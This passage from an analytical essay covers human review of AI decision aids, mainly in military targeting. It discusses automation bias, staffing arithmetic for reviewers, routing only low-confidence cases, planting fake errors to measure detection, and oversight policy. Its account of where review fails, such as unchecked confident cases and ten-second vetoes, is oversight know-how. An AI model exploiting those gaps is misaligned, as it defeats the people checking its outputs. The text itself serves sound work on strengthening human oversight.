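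Students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate overall. Those who received a wrong recommendation made significantly more mistakes than those who received a correct one. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, so the recommendation may not have caused all of those mistakes.

Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype should find the missiles that can reach the target and let the operator choose among them without a ranking. The computer would still check fuel and warheads, which is where it helps most, because checking 128 missiles by hand is tedious. Choosing without a ranking is slower, which may be unacceptable if the target is about to move.

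### How many reviewers 600 recommendations need

Suppose software makes 600 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking an hour's recommendations then takes 15 hours of work, so the organisation needs 15 reviewers working without pause. If reviewers spend a quarter of their time resting or handing over to colleagues, the organisation needs 20 on duty at once, or 60 to cover three eight-hour shifts. Even 20 may fall behind when recommendations arrive in bursts.

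If an organisation hires fewer reviewers but does not reduce the caseload, the reviewers have to decide what to skip. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about looking for the AI's weak points or concentrating on borderline answers. Some concentrated on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which are unlikely to contain the worst errors.

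A limit on cases per hour prevents this. At 90 seconds per case, a reviewer can check 40 cases an hour, and a team of ten can check 400. If 600 cases arrive in an hour, the other 200 wait if reviewers are in the loop and must approve each action, but go ahead without review if reviewers are on the loop and can only veto actions.

Cummings and Guerlain thought automation bias could arise under either arrangement, because the operator skips the earlier steps and only confirms the computer's choice. Their experiment did not compare the two. But a veto clearly depends more on having enough time. According to Cummings, Patriot operators in Iraq had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, less than the minute in the British account of the Tornado's loss.

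#### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

The organisation could instead send reviewers only the 10% of cases in which the software is least confident. Checking those 60 cases an hour would take 1.5 reviewers, but they would miss every error in the other 90%, where the software is more confident.

How much this matters depends on whether the software can identify which of its recommendations are likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 of the 600 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in those they check.

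| | Reviewers needed | Errors caught per hour | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 15 | 24 | 6 |
| Check the least confident tenth, which contains half the errors | 1.5 | 12 | 18 |
| Check the least confident tenth, when confidence is unrelated to errors | 1.5 | 2.4 | 27.6 |

Each reviewer catches five times as many errors in the second row as in the first. That trade-off is acceptable if an error means a misplaced noise complaint, but not if it means a strike on a school. Software working from an old database may also assign its highest confidence to wrong answers, because every record it consults repeats the same mistake.

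Checking a random sample of the confident cases would reveal this problem, though it would not stop most of the errors. A 5% sample adds 27 cases an hour and takes about two-thirds of one reviewer's time. In the second row's example, an eight-hour shift's sample would contain about six errors, and reviewers would catch about five. After a few weeks the organisation would know roughly how far it could trust the software's confidence.

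### Planting errors to measure detection

Almost every bag that airport X-ray screeners check is harmless, a problem familiar from other fast reviews. Many airports therefore use software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software shows that it was fictional, and otherwise it records a miss.

Other organisations could use the same method to measure their detection rate, which override rates cannot show. If an office plants 100 wrong recommendations in a month and its reviewers catch 70, the detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. At 90 seconds each, reviewing the 100 planted recommendations takes two and a half hours. The office should also include 100 recommendations it has confirmed are right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

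Planted errors can also train reviewers by giving them the experience of failure that helped Bahner's students. The errors have to resemble those the software really makes. A bus labelled as a tank tests whether reviewers look at the picture, while an out-of-date building record tests whether they can find out how old the record is. If nobody catches the outdated records, the reviewers may be competent but lack the information they need, in which case more training would not help.

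Planting errors is riskier when approval leads directly to action. An airport can hold a passenger's bag briefly while the system shows that the error was planted, but a false target must never reach a loaded weapon, and a false emergency must not take an ambulance away from a patient. Armies and ambulance services would do better to plant errors in exercises or on a copy of the live system, although people may be more alert if they know it is a test.

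Reviewers could also handle some cases without the aid. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI may erode the expertise people need to oversee it, as do Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Handling cases unaided is slow, but it keeps reviewers in practice and shows what they decide on their own.

### Whether the aid is still fast enough to be worth buying

Optimists can argue that most of the speed survives review, despite the usual objection that checking uses up the time a decision aid saves. Fifteen reviewers working in parallel still get through 600 recommendations an hour, and each recommendation waits only 90 seconds if a reviewer is free. The wage bill rises, though even 60 reviewers would be far fewer than the 2,000 people who did comparable work in 2003.

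That answer is persuasive for an ammunition depot or a benefits claim. It assumes that the army can find 60 competent people, which may be difficult given Shanahan's account of how few skilled targeteers remained by 2017. It also assumes that commanders won't respond to faster review by asking for more targets.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend amending Directive 3000.09 to require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If there were three stages and each check took 90 seconds, reviewing 600 targets an hour would occupy 45 reviewers without pause. The recommendation doesn't specify how long a careful review must take, so a hurried headquarters could claim to follow it with far fewer reviewers.

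The objection is strongest when the whole decision takes less than 90 seconds. A ship's crew facing a missile cannot wait for a second opinion, but a clearer display and practice with false alarms can still help. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that people may have to build in guardrails before deployment. They also recommend a slower layer of oversight, in which staff study results over days or weeks and then retrain the system, redesign it or restrict its use. This slower oversight protects only the people affected by later decisions.
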